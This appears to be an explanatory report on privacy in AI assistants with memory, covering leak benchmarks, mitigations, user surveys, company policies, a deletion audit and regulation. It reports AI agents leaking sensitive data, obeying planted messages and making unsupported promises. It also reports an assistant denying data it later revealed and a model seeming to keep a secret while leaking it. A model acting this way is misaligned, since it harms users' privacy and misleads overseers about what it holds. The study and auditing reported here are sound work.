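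*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested more recent models on office work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each committed at least one violation in 22% of runs, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 5 and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These violations included unsupported promises and obeying planted messages as well as leaks, but 18 of the 19 models sent sensitive data to the wrong audience at least once.

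### Prompts, filters and training

The easiest remedy is a prompt. In CIMemories, prompts that stressed privacy made models share either everything or nothing. Goel and Gurevych had more success when they made agents name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing. Across three models, this cut leaks from 51.7% to 16.2% of the scenarios that the agents didn't refuse. The share of scenarios in which they included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Perhaps this worked because the norm depends on the recipient, and a general warning about privacy doesn't mention the recipient.

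A filter can instead remove private details from a finished draft. When Goel and Gurevych tried this with a separate model, leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of scenarios, but the share of complete messages fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it deleted necessary facts too.

Filtering can also happen before the model writes anything. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, in *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sort memories into subject areas, but the model still receives the same memories. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes filtering memories by audience before they enter the context. A model writing to the landlord would then never receive the fact about depression, though the system as a whole would still hold it.

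A filter that checks memories one at a time can miss what they reveal together. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. A third conversation includes a public directory, which lists the code as a counselling programme at a particular clinic. None of these is sensitive alone, but together they show that the user is having counselling, and where and when.

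Yang and colleagues built 288 cases like this and tested six memory systems, using the same small model to write all the answers. The answers repeatedly revealed the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, although the task never required it. When the model had the complete conversations in its context, it did so in 22.9% of cases. To prevent this, a filter would have to check combinations of memories, including memories that became sensitive only when a later one arrived.

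Training could teach the model to ignore what a task doesn't need. *It Takes Two* (2026) defines the ideal result. Let $T$ be the task, $A$ the facts it needs and $D$ all the other facts about the user. The model $\pi$ should give every possible answer the same probability whether or not it has seen $D$:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid A, D, T) = \pi(\cdot \mid A, T).$$

The method uses two copies of the model as teachers. One receives explanations of why the facts in $A$ belong in the answer, and the other receives explanations of why those in $D$ don't. The trained model learns to favour text to which both teachers give a high probability. This model included necessary facts and withheld others more successfully than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

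The equation resembles differential privacy with an $\epsilon$ of zero for the facts in $D$. But a differential privacy proof covers every input, while training only makes the equation roughly true for cases like those in the training data. Someone also has to decide which facts belong in $D$.

Training can also teach a model to say too little. Tamber and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in two ways. When the judge scoring its answers could read people's explanations for each scenario, leaks fell from 56.1% to 28.6%, and omissions of necessary information fell slightly, from 53.4% to 51.2%. When a reward model trained only on people's preferences and leak labels scored the answers instead, leaks fell to 27.8%, but omissions rose to 62.4%.

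### What users accept

These tests rely on somebody's judgement of what is appropriate, and users may disagree with it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences. They had picked half of these themselves, and the software had picked the other half as especially sensitive.

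People were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, 3.2 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising, and 4.8 for those that were neither. Some people objected to mistakes, such as the software treating details from a pasted job advertisement as facts about the applicant. Others accepted that an inference was true but saw no reason for ChatGPT to have that information.

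Participants' comfort varied widely with who used the inference. They rated it at 3.75 if the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on participants' behalf. Each recipient was paired with a different purpose, so the study can't separate the effects of recipient and purpose. The sample was small and knew AI well, and the inferences came from a research tool, not from ChatGPT's own memory. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymization mattered more than how trustworthy the recipient was.

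*Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, compared what people want with what they get. It used the same survey and field study that found badly wrong dating-app suggestions. In the survey, 66% wanted a personalized answer about what to cook for dinner, but only 21% wanted one about Python code. When asked to write instructions for a chatbot, 22% told it not to personalize work topics, while 9% wanted personalization only for work. A default based on the majority would be wrong for many people.

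In the field study, chatbots generally personalized more than people said they wanted, except for cuisines and dating apps. But the study measured personalization by how many of a user's recommendations fell outside the five most common ones. A chatbot that varied its answers at random would also score highly, so the excess may be partly random variation.

People's behavior also differs from what they say about privacy. Participants were twice as likely to hand over their ChatGPT memories when offered an extra 40 cents. A click on "agree" may therefore be weak evidence that someone accepts a particular use of her data.

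### What the companies promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their models' behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotions only in ways that are accurate and relevant, and must not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

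OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits an assistant from steering users towards its own agenda, whether by manipulating them psychologically or by concealing relevant facts. Both documents would rule out a baseless hint that the woman will fall ill again if she resigns, but would allow a gentler tone because she has been depressed.

The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution also both reject sycophancy. The Model Spec's rule is easier to test, because it requires the facts in an answer to an objective question to stay the same however the user phrases it. The constitution goes further, saying that Claude should not encourage reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection. On personal data, the Model Spec restricts revealing private information about people. The constitution treats privacy as one of the values Claude must weigh, and bars businesses that build on Claude from using it to collect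 users' data illegally. Neither document lists what an assistant may tell a landlord, so the model has to judge that.

These rules govern what the model writes but don't cover what the company does with its records. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, OpenAI can personalize these ads using information including the current topic, past chats and memory. Also in February, Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertising.

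Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* compares other companies' policies. Meta can use conversations with its assistant to personalize advertising, but says it excludes sensitive topics such as health, politics and religion. The woman's depression should therefore not affect the advertisements she sees, but her wish for reassurance isn't among the excluded topics. Meta has also begun to offer Incognito Chat, whose contents it doesn't store.

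Apple handles requests on the user's device when it can and sends harder ones to servers. Apple says these servers use the data only to answer the request and don't let Apple read it. This limits how much of the user's history Apple can use for personalization, and the protection doesn't cover requests the user passes to ChatGPT.

Memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but users can switch it off. ChatGPT users can delete a single memory, delete the chat it came from, or tell ChatGPT what to forget, according to OpenAI in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). In November 2026 Google introduced a summary where people can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the summary is officially available only to adults in the US with a paid plan, though it also worked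 on a free account outside the US.

Google also lets people import memories and chats from other chatbots, as MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) reports. This makes it easier to leave a company, but it also gives another company what the user told the first one. A user who told one assistant about her debts under a promise of no advertising might transfer that information to a company with a different policy.

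### What an outsider can check

For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five products in June and July 2026. They created free accounts for two invented people and shared 83 kinds of personal information, with unusual details that the models were unlikely to guess. In some accounts the information came up in ordinary conversation, while in others the user pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember this".

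The researchers then deleted the chat history, checked the settings, and asked the assistant to see what remained in memory. Finally, they deleted everything, waited 48 hours because companies say deletion can take time, and asked again. The table shows the results for four general assistants. The first two columns come from the accounts with ordinary conversations.

| Assistant | Details stored | Details visible in settings | Recalled after deletion, ordinary chats | Recalled after deletion, pasted text |
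|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The first column counts a detail if any check found it, while the last two give the share of direct questions that the product answered with the right detail. On the second measure, ChatGPT scored 35.0% in the ordinary accounts before the final deletion, so deleting everything lowered its score by only about a quarter. Copilot's two results are so far apart that deletion may have failed or run late in one set of accounts. The audit used only two invented people per product, so it can show that deletion sometimes fails, but not how often. Google's new summary arrived after the audit and may have made more of Gemini's memory visible.

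Jarin and colleagues also had Gemini send emails, using prompts designed to draw out stored information. In 31.9% of attempts, it sent the recipient a detail that nobody had mentioned in that conversation. Some of these details concerned health, immigration status and family conflict.

An audit like this can prove that a company broke a promise but not that it kept one. When asked directly, Copilot responded that it didn't have a user's birth date, but its response to another prompt included the date. Outsiders also can't see copies that a company keeps for training or advertising. An auditor who finds no violations in 300 independent tests can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 1%. On a service that sends ten million such messages a day, there could still be up to about 100,000 violations daily.

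### Who sets the bounds

European law limits both what data companies collect and how they use it. The GDPR requires data minimization, and a separate rule requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. But companies specify the purposes themselves, and a broad one such as "personalizing your experience" can make a lot of data seem necessary.

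Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

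The second ban could cover an assistant that used the woman's debts to push her into a ruinous loan. It probably wouldn't cover one that used her wish for reassurance to keep her chatting for an extra hour, because that wish isn't a listed vulnerability and the harm may be too small or too hard to prove.

*Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers of control. Governments set limits that nobody can override, companies add their own limits within the law, and users adjust the system within both. In her case, the law would forbid exploiting her debts, the company might keep health information out of advertising, and she could tell the assistant never to mention her depression in emails. This allows for the differences in taste that Wang and colleagues found. However, companies that earn money from advertising would set the middle tier, and the proposal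 doesn't ensure that a model follows the rules.

### If the model or the company breaks the rule

The main objection to limits on use is that they work only while the model and the company behave well. If an assistant never had a fact, no bug, bad incentive or change of policy can make it reveal that fact.

A model can disclose private information by accident. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as data meant to make it more helpful, can weaken its ability to tell necessary memories from inappropriate ones. Such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes how an attacker can recover a secret number from a model's answers to harmless requests, even when the model is instructed to keep it secret. The model appears to follow the instruction, but the number still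 affects its choice of words.

Companies also change how they use what they know about their users. People who confided in ChatGPT before February 2026 were using a product without advertisements, but ChatGPT can now use its memory to help choose which advertisements to show. Hackers and courts can also obtain stored records, whatever the company intended.

But an assistant also needs to know about its user to protect them. If it doesn't know about the woman's debts, it can't warn her that a loan would ruin her, and if it can't recognise depression in her messages, it may forward a message that mentions her depression. Developers can also use path-specific objectives to remove some of the reward for manipulating people without removing what the AI knows about them.

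The objection and the reply are stronger at different times. The assistant needs to know how much she owes while it examines the loan offer. It doesn't need the company to keep the figure for years or use it to choose advertisements, and those uses depend most on the company continuing to behave well.
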